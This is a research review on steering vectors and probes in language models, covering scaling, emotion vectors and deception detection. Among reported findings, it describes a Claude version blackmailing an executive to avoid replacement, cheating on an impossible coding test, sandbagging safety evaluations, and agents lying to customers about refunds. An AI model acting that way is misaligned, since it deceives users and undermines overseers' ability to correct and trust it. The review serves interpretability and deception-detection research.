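| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings found | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

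Even with the best settings, about a quarter of the combinations did not recover half the accuracy. Size seemed to help task vectors, which worked decently in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters. Function vectors showed almost no such pattern. Post-training improved function vectors on average but made task vectors worse. The third method, DoLa, compares a model's predictions at early and late layers to make its answers more factual. On a test of truthfulness, it clearly helped Llama 1 and Pythia, but not the other families.

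Da Silva and colleagues looked for an explanation in architectural features such as the number of layers and the type of attention, but found no clear pattern. Their vectors represent tasks rather than traits and don't involve refusal, so the results bear only indirectly on persona vectors. Still, they are a good reason not to assume that a steering method that worked in two or three models will work in a new one.

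Models of similar size can differ too. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) steered four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters towards and away from seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. For each behaviour, Raj chose the setting that had the largest effect without lowering accuracy on general benchmarks by more than a set limit. With a limit of 1 percentage point, only 37.5% of the chosen settings passed on new data, compared with 72.7% for 3 points. Raj concludes that the usable range depends on the model as well as on the behaviour and the layer.

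Average effects also hide failures on individual prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which vectors that worked on average had no effect, or the opposite effect, on some samples.

The nearest thing to a test of size alone uses the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 chat. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, extracted a refusal vector from each, using pairs of ready-made answers, and found that steering had less effect in the larger models. They summarise the decline as

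$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\,e^{-0.42x}$$

where $x$ is the number of parameters in billions and $y$ is the peak effect. The formula gives about 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for the 13B model and 0.08 for the 70B model, so nearly all of the decline comes between the two smaller models. A curve with three adjustable numbers can pass through almost any three points that fall and level off like this. The good fit is therefore no evidence of a general law.

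Ali and colleagues suspect that the extra computation in larger models drowns out the vector. Another possibility is that larger models just need a stronger push. In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*,

 published in 2025, the graph of steering effect against strength for Llama 3 70B looks like a stretched copy of the graph for Llama 3 8B. The 70B model reached the same peak, and its text suffered less at high strengths. A researcher who tried only one moderate strength would have concluded that the larger model was harder to steer.

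Larger base models seem easier to steer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) compared five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters on 23 simple concepts, such as which continent a place is in. Steering worked for 5 concepts in the smallest model and 9 in the largest. It raised the probability of the target word by an average of 0.011 in the smallest model and 0.037 in the largest. The number of steerable concepts levelled off after 2.8 billion parameters.

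According to Billa, steering works when the model's output layer can already decode the concept from the activations. How well it could do this varied more between concepts than between models. A measurement on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model predicted which concepts would steer well in Llama-3.1-8B, with a rank correlation of 0.85. Like Ali and colleagues, Billa supplied the text used to extract the vectors, so neither study can show what happens when the model has to act out the trait itself.

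### Why there may be no single trend

Capability and safety training can pull the pass rate in opposite directions. Let $w$ be the share of prompts on which a model agrees to play the role, and let $c$ be the share of those performances that are convincing. The pass rate is then

$$p = c\,w$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model agrees to play a villain 95% of the time and is convincing in 40% of its attempts, which gives a pass rate of 38%. A medium-sized model that agrees 80% of the time and is convincing in 80% of its attempts has a pass rate of 64%. A large model that agrees only 30% of the time and is convincing in 95% of its attempts has a pass rate of about 29%. If all three always agreed to play a comedian, and were as convincing in that role as they were as villains, their pass rates would be 40%, 80% and 95%. Pass rates would then rise steadily with model size for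 humour, but rise and then fall for evil.

Larger models are not necessarily less willing to play immoral characters, because willingness depends on what the developer trained the model to avoid. OLMo-3.1-32B became much worse at playing immoral characters after preference training, with no change in size. Among strong chat models, general ability did not predict how well they played villains. Reasoning may also give a model another opportunity to refuse. When Zeng and colleagues steered with a vector taken from a related fine-tuned model, the remaining refusals came from the chain of thought.

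A higher pass rate would not necessarily give a purer direction, because a model that is better at role-play may express more malice but also depart further from the default assistant.

Chia and colleagues ran one version of the persona pipeline on models with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They dropped one trait for all three models, and "normalizing finality in crisis" for the 14B model only, because these had so little measurable effect. The second trait means treating a desperate person's talk of an ending as normal, so the largest model may have refused or softened the role. But the models (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B) differ in family or generation as well as size, and the researchers searched every layer of the smallest model but only every second layer of the other two. One missing trait is not enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

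No study found so far varies only capability across finished chat models and measures the effect on persona vectors. Ali and colleagues come closest, but they tested only refusal, and their method did not require the models to write anything. The OLMo pretraining snapshots vary in ability within one model, but they were taken before most of the training that affects willingness.

A better experiment would use several model sizes from one family with the same post-training. For each model, the researcher would report how often it refused, how many of the remaining responses passed, and how similar the vectors were across prompt wordings. The steering tests would use a range of strengths, scaled to the typical length of each model's activations. Including a trait that safety training does not target, such as humour, would show the effect of competence when models are willing to role-play the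 trait close to 100% of the time.

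## Directions from acting compared with directions from reading

Models rarely refuse to express ordinary emotions. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025), prompting for an emotion produced it about 99% of the time. Emotions therefore allow a fairly direct test of how much acting affects the extracted direction. A researcher extracts one direction for sadness while the model writes something sad (generation-based extraction) and another while the model reads finished text about sadness (comprehension-based extraction). If the two directions match, acting contributes little. If they differ, the cause may be acting or any other difference between the two procedures.

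Given the same sequence of tokens, a transformer computes the same activations whether it wrote the tokens itself or received them from the researcher. Compared with reading, acting therefore adds an instruction to express the emotion, which stays in the model's context, and text in the model's own style. A controlled comparison of acting and reading would change only the instruction and the style of the text.

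### How researchers build emotion vectors

*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compares the two kinds of extraction for 20 emotions. In the generation procedure, the model writes ten stories for each emotion from five prompt templates. Jeong records the activation at the model's middle layer halfway through each story and averages over the stories, then subtracts the average for neutral stories and scales the result to length 1 to get the emotion vector. In the comprehension procedure, the model reads three ready-made passages for each emotion, and Jeong uses the activation at the last token of each passage.

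Jeong presents the generation procedure as adapted from one by Anthropic, but Anthropic's procedure falls somewhere between acting and reading. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write one-paragraph stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through details such as sweaty palms or a shaking voice. The researchers then averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token onwards.

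They seem to have recorded these activations while Claude read the finished stories without the original writing instruction. They call the stories "off-policy", meaning the model wouldn't produce that text in that context, and they treat a story framed as the assistant's reply as a separate variant. So Claude wrote the stories as an author describing someone else's feelings, and the vectors come from Claude reading them afterwards.

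| | Jeong, generation | Jeong, comprehension | Sofroniew and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the text | The model itself | Prepared in advance | The model itself |
| Writing instruction in context | Yes | No | Apparently not |
| Texts per emotion | 10 | 3 | 1,200 |
| Tokens used | One, halfway through | The last one | All from the 50th on |
| What the researcher subtracts | Neutral average | Neutral average | Average over all emotions, then patterns common in neutral text |

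Other researchers have the model read text it did not write. In *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B reads stories written by Claude Opus 4.5. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) uses 7,417 labelled texts from GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments, so no language model has to portray an emotion.

### Why generation scored better

Jeong measured how well each set of vectors separates emotions by averaging the cosine similarity between the vectors for different emotions. A lower average means better separation. If the "happy" and "sad" vectors are almost parallel, projecting a text onto them gives almost the same score, so the researcher can't tell the two emotions apart. Generation had the lower average in all seven comparisons.

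| Model | Generation | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B, instruct | 0.357 | 0.665 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruct | 0.441 | 0.596 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 0.493 | 0.606 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 0.442 | 0.601 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 0.633 | 0.668 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.531 | 0.630 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.439 | 0.597 |

However, vectors can be far apart without being accurate. If a model sets its happy stories at weddings and its sad ones at funerals, the vectors may be far apart because they encode weddings and funerals. An accurate set of vectors should also keep some emotions close together, such as "angry" and "hostile", so lower average similarity isn't always better.

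Even vectors that contain no information about emotion can score well. Suppose that emotional and neutral texts produce the same activations apart from random error. The vector for emotion $i$ is then

$$v_i = \varepsilon_i - \varepsilon_0$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is the error in the average for that emotion and $\varepsilon_0$ is the error in the neutral average. Every vector contains the same $\varepsilon_0$. If the errors are about equally large and unrelated to one another, the cosine between any two vectors is about

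$$\frac{\lVert\varepsilon_0\rVert^2}{\lVert\varepsilon_i\rVert^2+\lVert\varepsilon_0\rVert^2} = 0.5$$

These meaningless vectors would beat every comprehension score in the table and two of the generation scores. Steering with emotion vectors did change the models' text in the expected direction, which suggests that Jeong's vectors aren't noise. But we can't use the separation score to judge which procedure represents emotions better.

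Jeong's check against anisotropy doesn't solve the problem. Anisotropy is the tendency of a model's activations to point in similar directions whatever the text is about. Jeong measured it as the average cosine similarity between activations for 20 neutral factual sentences, which was 0.808 in SmolLM2. The emotion vectors averaged only 0.357, and Jeong takes the gap to confirm real emotional structure. But Jeong subtracted a neutral average from the emotion vectors, which removes much of what all activations share, and did not do the same for the neutral sentences. Pure noise would also fall well below 0.808 after that subtraction.

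The statistical test is also weaker than it looks. Jeong reports an effect size of −107.5, a difference of more than a hundred standard deviations between the two methods, but this figure comes from SmolLM2 alone. Jeong recalculated that model's score ten times for generation, leaving out a different story each time, and three times for comprehension, leaving out a different passage. Any two of the ten generation results share eight of their nine stories, so they are bound to be very similar, and dividing the difference between the methods by such a small spread produces a very large effect size. The p-value of 0.007 is the lowest that a two-sided comparison of ten values with three can give.

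There may also have been fewer than ten different stories. Jeong had the models always choose the most likely next token, so the same prompt should produce the same story each time. Unless something else in the prompts varied, five templates would give only five distinct stories. The gap in SmolLM2 is still large enough that it probably isn't due to which texts happened to be included. Its cause is hard to identify, though, because the procedures differ in the number of texts, their content and the position of the token, as well as in whether the model writes the texts.

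The paper's description of the models is also confusing. It lists nine models, but only two of them, both versions of Llama 3.2 3B, appear in the comparison of generation with comprehension. The other five comparisons use SmolLM2, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which aren't on the list. Jeong describes generation as a method for instruct models only, but reports generation scores for three base models.

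### Instruction tuning and size

Instruct models are generally better than base models at following a request to write a sad story. If generation measures both this ability and the representation of sadness, instruction tuning should improve separation more in generation than in comprehension. With instruction tuning, the generation score improved from 0.633 to 0.441 in Llama 3.2 3B and from 0.531 to 0.493 in Llama 3.1 8B, but barely changed in Mistral 7B.

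Jeong concludes that instruction tuning strengthens emotion during writing but leaves the representation during reading largely intact, and that generation reflects both the model's representation of emotion and its ability to use that representation. This is close to the performance view. But the comprehension score in Llama 3.2 3B also improved, from 0.668 to 0.596 (lower is better), and these are the highest and lowest comprehension scores in the table. The larger change in generation could come from better stories or from stories that differ more from one another in subject matter.

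Larger models also did not consistently separate emotions better. SmolLM2, the smallest model compared, had the best generation score. The instruct version of Llama 3.2 3B did better than that of Llama 3.1 8B, but the 3B base version did worse than the 8B one.

The cosine similarity between opposite emotions was not negative in any model. In SmolLM2, for example, it was 0.322 for happy and sad. Jeong suggests that small models may not organise emotions from pleasant to unpleasant as clearly as Claude does. The choice of baseline is another likely reason. Subtracting a neutral average leaves every vector with a component common to all emotional stories, which raises the cosines. Subtracting the average over all emotions, as Sofroniew and colleagues did, makes the vectors sum to zero, so some cosines must be negative.

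van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, did find this organisation in two fairly small models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Each model read stories that it had written itself and stories that the other had written. The researchers then found the main axis of variation among the emotion vectors at each layer and compared it with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. At the best layer, the correlation was between 0.72 and 0.83 for all four combinations of reader and writer, compared with 0.81 in Claude.

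How well the directions captured arousal, the intensity of an emotion, depended much more on which model wrote the stories. The second axis correlated with human ratings of arousal at no more than 0.21 when either model read Apertus's stories, but at 0.45 in Apertus and 0.41 in Gemma when they read Gemma's. Since both models did better with Gemma's stories, a match between reader and writer can't explain the difference. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity. If so, comprehension-based extraction still depends on how well the writer can portray the emotion, but the writer no longer has to be the model under study.

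### The same map of emotions in different models

A follow-up, *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026), based its main analysis on comprehension to avoid mixing the emotion with role-play. The study covered base and instruct versions of six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Jeong gave each one short third-person passages for 20 emotions and a neutral category, took the last token's activation, and subtracted the average over all 21 categories. For each model, Jeong used the layer where the vectors were furthest apart.

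Vectors from different models can't be compared directly, because the models' residual streams have different sizes and coordinates. Jeong instead used representational similarity analysis, which compares the relationships among the vectors. For each model, the researcher calculates the cosine between every pair of emotions, which gives 210 numbers for 21 categories. The similarity between models $A$ and $B$ is the rank correlation between their two lists:

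$$\rho_{AB} = \mathrm{Spearman}\big(\cos(v_i^A,v_j^A),\; \cos(v_i^B,v_j^B)\big) \quad \text{over all pairs } i<j$$

If "happy" is close to "blissful" and far from "gloomy" in both models, and the other pairs are similarly consistent, $\rho_{AB}$ is close to 1, even if the vectors point in completely different directions in the two models.

Among the instruct versions of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, SmolLM2, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. The correlation between the base and instruct versions of each model was 0.92 or higher. Instruction tuning therefore had little effect on this map of emotions in these models, even though it can greatly change how a model behaves.

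The instruct version of the sixth model, Gemma-3 1B, had correlations of only 0.53 to 0.63 with the other five instruct models, and its base version correlated with every other model at about 0.2. The base version's anisotropy was 0.997, so unrelated neutral sentences produced almost parallel activations. Jeong treats comparisons with it as unreliable. Its activations also became numerically unstable in later layers, so numerical error may partly explain its unusual geometry.

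All five models read the same passages, which may account for part of their agreement. If the happy and blissful passages both describe celebrations, any competent reader will find them similar. Sofroniew and colleagues say of their own results that a simple text-embedding model would probably show a similar arrangement of emotions. The follow-up is good evidence that the five models interpret the texts alike, but weaker evidence that they have the same emotional dispositions.

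The geometry also changed with model size. Across the twelve models, larger ones had lower anisotropy (rank correlation −0.82) and a narrower spread of cosines between emotions (correlation −0.89). Jeong says a wide spread means the model distinguishes emotions well, but then interprets the narrower spread in larger models as better differentiation. By the paper's own definition, it should mean worse differentiation, so these figures don't show that larger models represent emotions better.

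### Agreement between acting and reading

The first paper compared separation scores, so it couldn't show whether acting and reading arrange the emotions in the same way. The follow-up tested this in the instruct versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Jeong repeated the earlier generation procedure with the models' weights stored as 16-bit numbers, which are more precise than the 8-bit numbers used for these two models before. The table gives rank correlations between the resulting maps of emotions.

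| Comparison | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and generation, both 16-bit | 0.091 | 0.355 |
| Reading at 16-bit and generation at 8-bit | 0.409 | 0.325 |
| Generation at 16-bit and at 8-bit | 0.215 | 0.527 |
| Two generation set-ups | 0.019 | 0.033 |

Taken at face value, the first row favours the performance view. In Mistral, the pattern of which emotions are close together when the model reads is almost unrelated to the pattern when it writes. The two patterns agree more in Llama, but still far less than the patterns of different models reading the same passages.

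This comparison changes more than the method, although Jeong calls it the clean comparison of methods. The reading vectors come from the last token, and the generation vectors come from the middle of the story. The two methods also use different baselines and different layers (in Mistral, layer 13 for reading and the middle layer for generation). The reading map comes from ready-made passages, while the generation map comes from whatever stories the model wrote.

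The third row suggests that the generation procedure itself is unreliable. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers changes each activation only slightly, but when two next words are almost equally likely, a slight change can affect which one the model picks, and the rest of the story then differs. The comparison may therefore be roughly equivalent to running the procedure twice with different stories. In Mistral, two such runs agreed at only 0.215.

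If we treat that figure as the reliability of the procedure, the vectors from generation should correlate with any other measurement by no more than its square root, about 0.46 for Mistral and 0.73 for Llama. Mistral's 8-bit vectors agreed with reading at 0.409, close to that limit, while its 16-bit vectors agreed at 0.091. This calculation is rough, since lower precision may also change the representation itself. But the very low agreement in Mistral could be mostly noise, so we shouldn't give much weight to the difference between the two models.

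The fourth row compares two set-ups that differ in eight details of generation, including the prompt, the number of stories, the layer, the token position and the baseline. Their maps were almost unrelated. One set-up appears to have used a single randomly sampled story per emotion, which would be enough to make its map very noisy. The paper also describes one of the set-ups inconsistently, first as the original 8-bit procedure and later as a 16-bit one. It can't be the 8-bit procedure in the third row, because the correlations are different. Jeong accepts that the advantage for generation in the first paper may be specific to its settings.

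A more direct test would be to calculate the cosine between a "sad" vector from writing and a "sad" vector from reading, which is possible within one model because both vectors are in the same space. Neither paper reports this cosine. When Nguyen and colleagues calculated it for a different behaviour, the agreement varied widely between models. Representational similarity can't replace this test, because two sets of vectors can have the same internal arrangement but point in different directions.

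Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write dialogues between a person and an AI, assigning each speaker a random emotion. They extracted one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotion and another for the other participant's. Vectors from the two sets were nearly at right angles to each other, but the relationships among the emotions were very similar in both.

### What reading captures

Extracting directions from reading doesn't require the model to agree to a role or play it convincingly, so the method also works for base models and for undesirable traits. For example, a model like gpt-oss-20b, which refused to write evil examples, could still read them. The comprehension scores in Jeong's first paper also varied much less than the generation scores, ranging from 0.596 to 0.668 compared with 0.357 to 0.633. However, all the models read the same passages, which would make their scores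 similar even if the vectors mostly captured the passages' subject matter.

Experiments on Claude provide some evidence that emotion vectors depend little on whether the model is telling the story. When Sofroniew and colleagues presented the stories as the assistant's reply to a user, they got vectors very similar to the originals. Vectors for the speaker's emotion were also much the same whether the speaker was the assistant, the human or a character with a generic name. This supports the idea that a model uses the same representation for an emotion it expresses as the assistant and one it attributes to someone else. But the texts were all written in advance, so Claude was not deciding how to express an emotion when the researchers took the measurements.

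On the opposing interpretation, directions from reading capture what a text is about but miss the disposition to act on it. A model can recognise grief without being inclined to write mournfully. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) distinguishes a model's internal representation of an emotion from its policy for expressing it. The tested models rarely replied with anger or disgust by default, even to users who expressed those emotions. In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) describe changing a model's internal perception of emotion, which need not be the same as making the model act on it.

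It also matters whose emotion the model is reading about. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude with the vector for its own fear as the speaker, it wrote that it didn't know what to do and needed help. With the vector for the other speaker's fear, it reassured the other person that they were safe. Both vectors come from processing text about fear, but they lead to nearly opposite behaviour, and a researcher who averages over a whole dialogue could mix them.

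Other results from Claude make it unlikely that the story vectors contain only subject matter. When the Tylenol dose in a user's message was changed from 1,000 mg to 8,000 mg, the "terrified" score rose in the later layers, although only one digit had changed. Emotion scores at the last token before Claude's reply had a correlation of 0.87 with scores during the reply, compared with 0.59 for scores at the end of the user's message. The vectors appear to track the tone of what Claude is about to write as well as what it has just read.

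The vectors also affected Claude's choices. In one test, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Steering with the "desperate" vector raised the rate of blackmail from 22% to 72% of runs. In a programming task with a test that no honest solution could pass, the same kind of steering raised the rate of cheating from 30% to 100%, often without any sign of desperation in the text. The vector therefore probably does more than add the vocabulary of desperate characters.

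But these vectors come from stories that Claude wrote itself, so they can't show that reading somebody else's text would work equally well. They also capture some emotional situations better than others. Sofroniew and colleagues built separate vectors from dialogues in which a speaker felt one emotion but displayed another, such as being angry but acting calm. These had very low cosine similarity to the story vectors for the same emotions. Steering with them tended to make characters deny the emotion, so the dialogue vectors seem to represent hiding a feeling more than having it.

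A researcher who extracts a direction for a trait like malice from a model's reading needs to choose both the texts and the tokens carefully. A victim's description of cruelty and a cruel person's plan for it are both about malice, but only the plan makes the model predict what a malicious speaker will say next. Text from the cruel person's point of view is probably the better source for a direction meant to detect malice in the model's own output. The texts should include calm, polite villains as well as openly hostile ones, or the direction will be biased towards hostility, as it would be if it came from a model that plays villains crudely.

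## Instructed behaviour compared with spontaneous behaviour

A model can lie because it is instructed to or because its situation rewards lying. Deception is therefore a good test of whether a direction extracted from role-play also describes behaviour that nobody requested. If the contrast between honest and dishonest prompts isolates the concept of deception, instructed and spontaneous lies should yield the same direction, and a probe trained on one kind should detect the other. If the contrast mostly reflects playing the role of a liar, probes trained on instructed lies should miss many spontaneous ones.

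*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports that most research on strategic deception relies on explicitly prompted or strongly guided scenarios. That research therefore can't settle how instructed behaviour compares with spontaneous behaviour, but a few recent studies do compare the two.

### How often models lie with and without instructions

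*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests 18 models acting as customer-service agents. In a typical case, the rules entitle a customer to a refund to their card, but the company would rather keep the money. The researchers first asked the model what the customer was owed and scored only the cases it got right, to avoid mistaking ignorance for lying. In one condition, the prompt gave the model a business reason to withhold the refund without mentioning lying. In the other, it told the model to deny the entitlement and invent an explanation. A simulated customer started with low, medium or high trust in the agent, which affected how often it checked the agent's claims. The table shows how often five of the models lied when the customer started with low trust.

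| Model | Incentive only | Instructed to lie |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.12% | 82.81% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 9.38% | 87.50% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 31.77% | 92.19% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.12% | 85.94% |

The researchers interpret the instructed rate as a model's capability to deceive and the incentive-only rate as its propensity. Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro have nearly the same instructed rate but very different incentive-only rates. The instructed rate also depends on willingness, since GPT-5.5 could surely write a false excuse about a refund. The gap between the columns also reflects more than the instruction to deceive, because the instructed prompt assigned a deceptive role and contained worked examples that may have shown the models how to lie.

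MiniMax-M2.7's percentages correspond to 53 instructed lies and 2 spontaneous ones in 64 cases. A researcher could easily build a deception direction from the instructed lies, but would have almost no examples of the spontaneous lying it is supposed to detect.

### Probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions

The best-known attempt to get around this shortage is *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025). They told Llama 3.3 70B to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person, then gave it the opening of a simple factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the". The text was the same in both conditions and the model hadn't written it. They trained a probe to predict which instruction the model had received, leaving out the last five tokens so that the probe couldn't learn from whether the statement turned out to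 be true.

They then tested the probe on responses the model wrote itself, in scenarios that included concealing insider trading, deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations, and role-playing. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives the AUROC as 0.96 to 0.999. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe transferred impressively, given that its training examples contained no lies by the model.

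Some of the reported performance depended on where the researchers set the threshold for calling a response deceptive. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the experiment and found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe scores whole responses. With the intended threshold, which should wrongly flag 1% of honest responses, the probe detected 73.2% of the lies in the role-playing test instead of 96%. The correction doesn't change the AUROC figures, which don't depend on a threshold.

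The wording of the instructions matters a great deal. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes of this type on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, and none of the other three factors explained more than 3%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%. If every pair isolated the same concept of deception, the wording should hardly matter. (Some of the variance may be unsurprising, because 7 of the 57 pairs they generated concerned harmless behaviour such as joking.)

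They also wrote a pair of instructions for each of 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and giving a convenient answer under pressure. The table compares Gemma's AUROC for the original "pretend" instructions with the best of these pairs on four of the ten test sets.

| Test | Original instructions | Best type of deception |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of a claim | 0.984 | 0.985 |
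| Writing disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Doing badly on evaluations | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying about known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |

The original probe did best where the prompt explicitly instructed the model to lie, and worst where the prompt only put it under pressure. This is what we'd expect if the probe mostly detects role-play. The figures in the right-hand column are optimistic because Natarajan and colleagues picked the best probe after seeing the results. But the choice wasn't just luck, because when they picked a probe using half of a test set, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

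Gemma's activations may still contain the necessary information despite the low scores. Probes trained directly on examples from a test set reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets, although such probes can also exploit quirks of that set. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), which compares eight earlier probes on personas that contradict the facts, likewise identifies the choice of training examples as the main difference between the probes.

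### Detecting the instruction instead of the lie

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that these probes detect the intent to deceive, but one of their examples suggests a weaker conclusion. The prompt made Gemma a Boeing spokesperson, responsible for protecting the company's reputation even if that meant leaving things out. Gemma truthfully answered a question about whether Boeing had known of software problems with the 737 MAX, but the original probe flagged the answer as deceptive. A probe trained with instructions about overt lies classified it correctly. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the original probe may respond to telling the truth when the role calls for a lie. It may simply detect that the situation calls for deception, whether or not the model deceives.

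Jayabahu shows when a training set can distinguish being told to lie from lying. Suppose that half of the prompts tell the model to be honest and half tell it to lie, and that obeying the second instruction always requires a false answer. The two labels then agree on a share

$$\gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-d_{\text{honest}}) + d_{\text{deceptive}}\big]$$

of the examples, where $d_{\text{honest}}$ and $d_{\text{deceptive}}$ are the rates at which the model lies under each instruction. If the model always obeys, $\gamma = 1$ and the labels are identical, so nothing in the training data can tell the probe which one to learn.

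Jayabahu measured these rates in a simple game in which the prompt gives the model a secret value of 0 or 1 and a rival asks for it. Gemma 2 9B never lied when told to be honest and always lied when told to lie, so $\gamma$ was 1. Llama 3.1 8B lied 11.8% of the time when told to be honest and 68.8% of the time when told to lie, so $\gamma$ was about 0.785. Gemma, which followed the instructions more reliably, therefore produces more ambiguous training data. Filtering out responses that don't follow the instruction, as the persona pipeline does, would make the labels agree even more.

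Using ready-made responses doesn't remove the problem. When Jayabahu inserted responses that didn't mention the secret value, the model told no lies, yet a probe could still distinguish the two instructions almost perfectly on randomly split data. When both the wording and the rounds of the game were held out, its AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.95. So a probe's high accuracy at telling the instructions apart is not evidence that it detects lies.

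### Both kinds of lie in one model

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared spontaneous and instructed lies in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. GPT-5 mini wrote the scenarios. In each one, the system prompt assigns Llama a job and states a fact, and the user asks about that fact.

In the instructed dataset, the system prompt ends by telling the model to answer honestly, deceive by fabrication (stating something false) or deceive by omission (leaving out something relevant). In one scenario, the model manages delivery vehicles, one of which needed remote help to finish a delivery, and the user asks whether the vehicle finished on its own. In the spontaneous dataset, the prompt gives the model a motive to deceive instead of an instruction. In one scenario, the model compiles safety logs for a factory where a faulty guard injured a worker, and reporting this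 would lead to a stop-work order and heavy fines. The user asks whether a guard failure caused an injury.

Luikham labelled the instructed responses by their instructions, regardless of what the model wrote. GPT-4.1 mini classified each spontaneous response as honest, a fabrication or an omission. Luikham dropped the ties and balanced honest responses against deceptive ones. A human rater who checked 120 responses agreed with its labels about 85% of the time on fabrication and 82% on omission. The spontaneous lies may still involve some role-play, because the prompt assigns a job and spells out the downside of honesty, which the model could take as a hint.

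For each dataset, Luikham subtracted the average activation for honest responses from the average for deceptive ones. At layer 35, using the response tokens, the instructed and spontaneous directions had a cosine similarity of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, compared with about 0.011 for random directions. So instructed and spontaneous deception share something in this model. But for fabrication, the shared part accounts for only about 27% of either direction's squared length. Some of the mismatch could be noise, since two directions from separate samples of the same kind of lie wouldn't match exactly either.

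At the last prompt token, just before the model starts to answer, the cosines were only 0.052 and 0.008. The instructed contrast there compares activations after the instruction "answer honestly" with activations after "answer deceptively". The spontaneous contrast compares similar prompts that happened to lead to different answers, so the two directions may have little in common.

Luikham also trained probes on each dataset and tested them on both. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on honest responses and accuracy on deceptive ones.

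| Trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.980 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.934 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.893 |

Spontaneous lies were harder to detect even for a probe trained on them, which explains part of the gap between 0.980 and 0.893. When tested on the other kind of lie, the spontaneous probe kept 98% of the accuracy of a probe trained on that kind, and the instructed probe kept 96%. The asymmetry is therefore small when the task is only to distinguish lies from honest answers.

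However, 0.893 is the instructed probe's best result, which Luikham got by training on the last prompt token and applying the probe to response tokens at layer 35. In one run, the same approach gave chance accuracy at layers 20 and 25 and only 0.638 at layer 30. The spontaneous probe scored at least 0.82 on instructed lies at every layer tested. A researcher who had only instructed examples couldn't have known which layer to choose, because probes trained and tested on the instructed responses scored 1.000 at every layer.

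The asymmetry is much larger when the probe classifies the type of deception. A probe trained on instructed responses correctly classified only 16.4% of the spontaneous fabrications and 39.3% of the omissions, but 99.5% of the honest answers. A probe trained on spontaneous responses correctly classified 92.5% of the spontaneous fabrications and all of the instructed fabrications. A general shift in activations between the datasets could cause some of these errors by pushing scores below the probe's threshold, even if the direction still carried useful information.

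Luikham suggests that spontaneous lies leave subtler traces, so a probe trained on them also detects obvious ones. The judge's noisier labels may also have kept the spontaneous probe from relying on features specific to its dataset. Both explanations are compatible with the possibility that a probe learns to detect the instruction to lie when the prompts contain one. The spontaneous prompts contain no such instruction, so the spontaneous probe could not have learned to detect it.

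### Steering with each direction

The instructed directions were generally better for steering. Luikham used directions from the last prompt token because these worked best, scaled them all to the same length, and applied them at layers 19 to 32. The scores are the judge's average ratings for the given type of deception, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Prompts | Steering | Type | Before | Instructed direction | Spontaneous direction |
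|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motive to lie | Away from lying | Fabrication | 6.2 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| Motive to lie | Away from lying | Omission | 49.7 | 17.4 | 14.0 |
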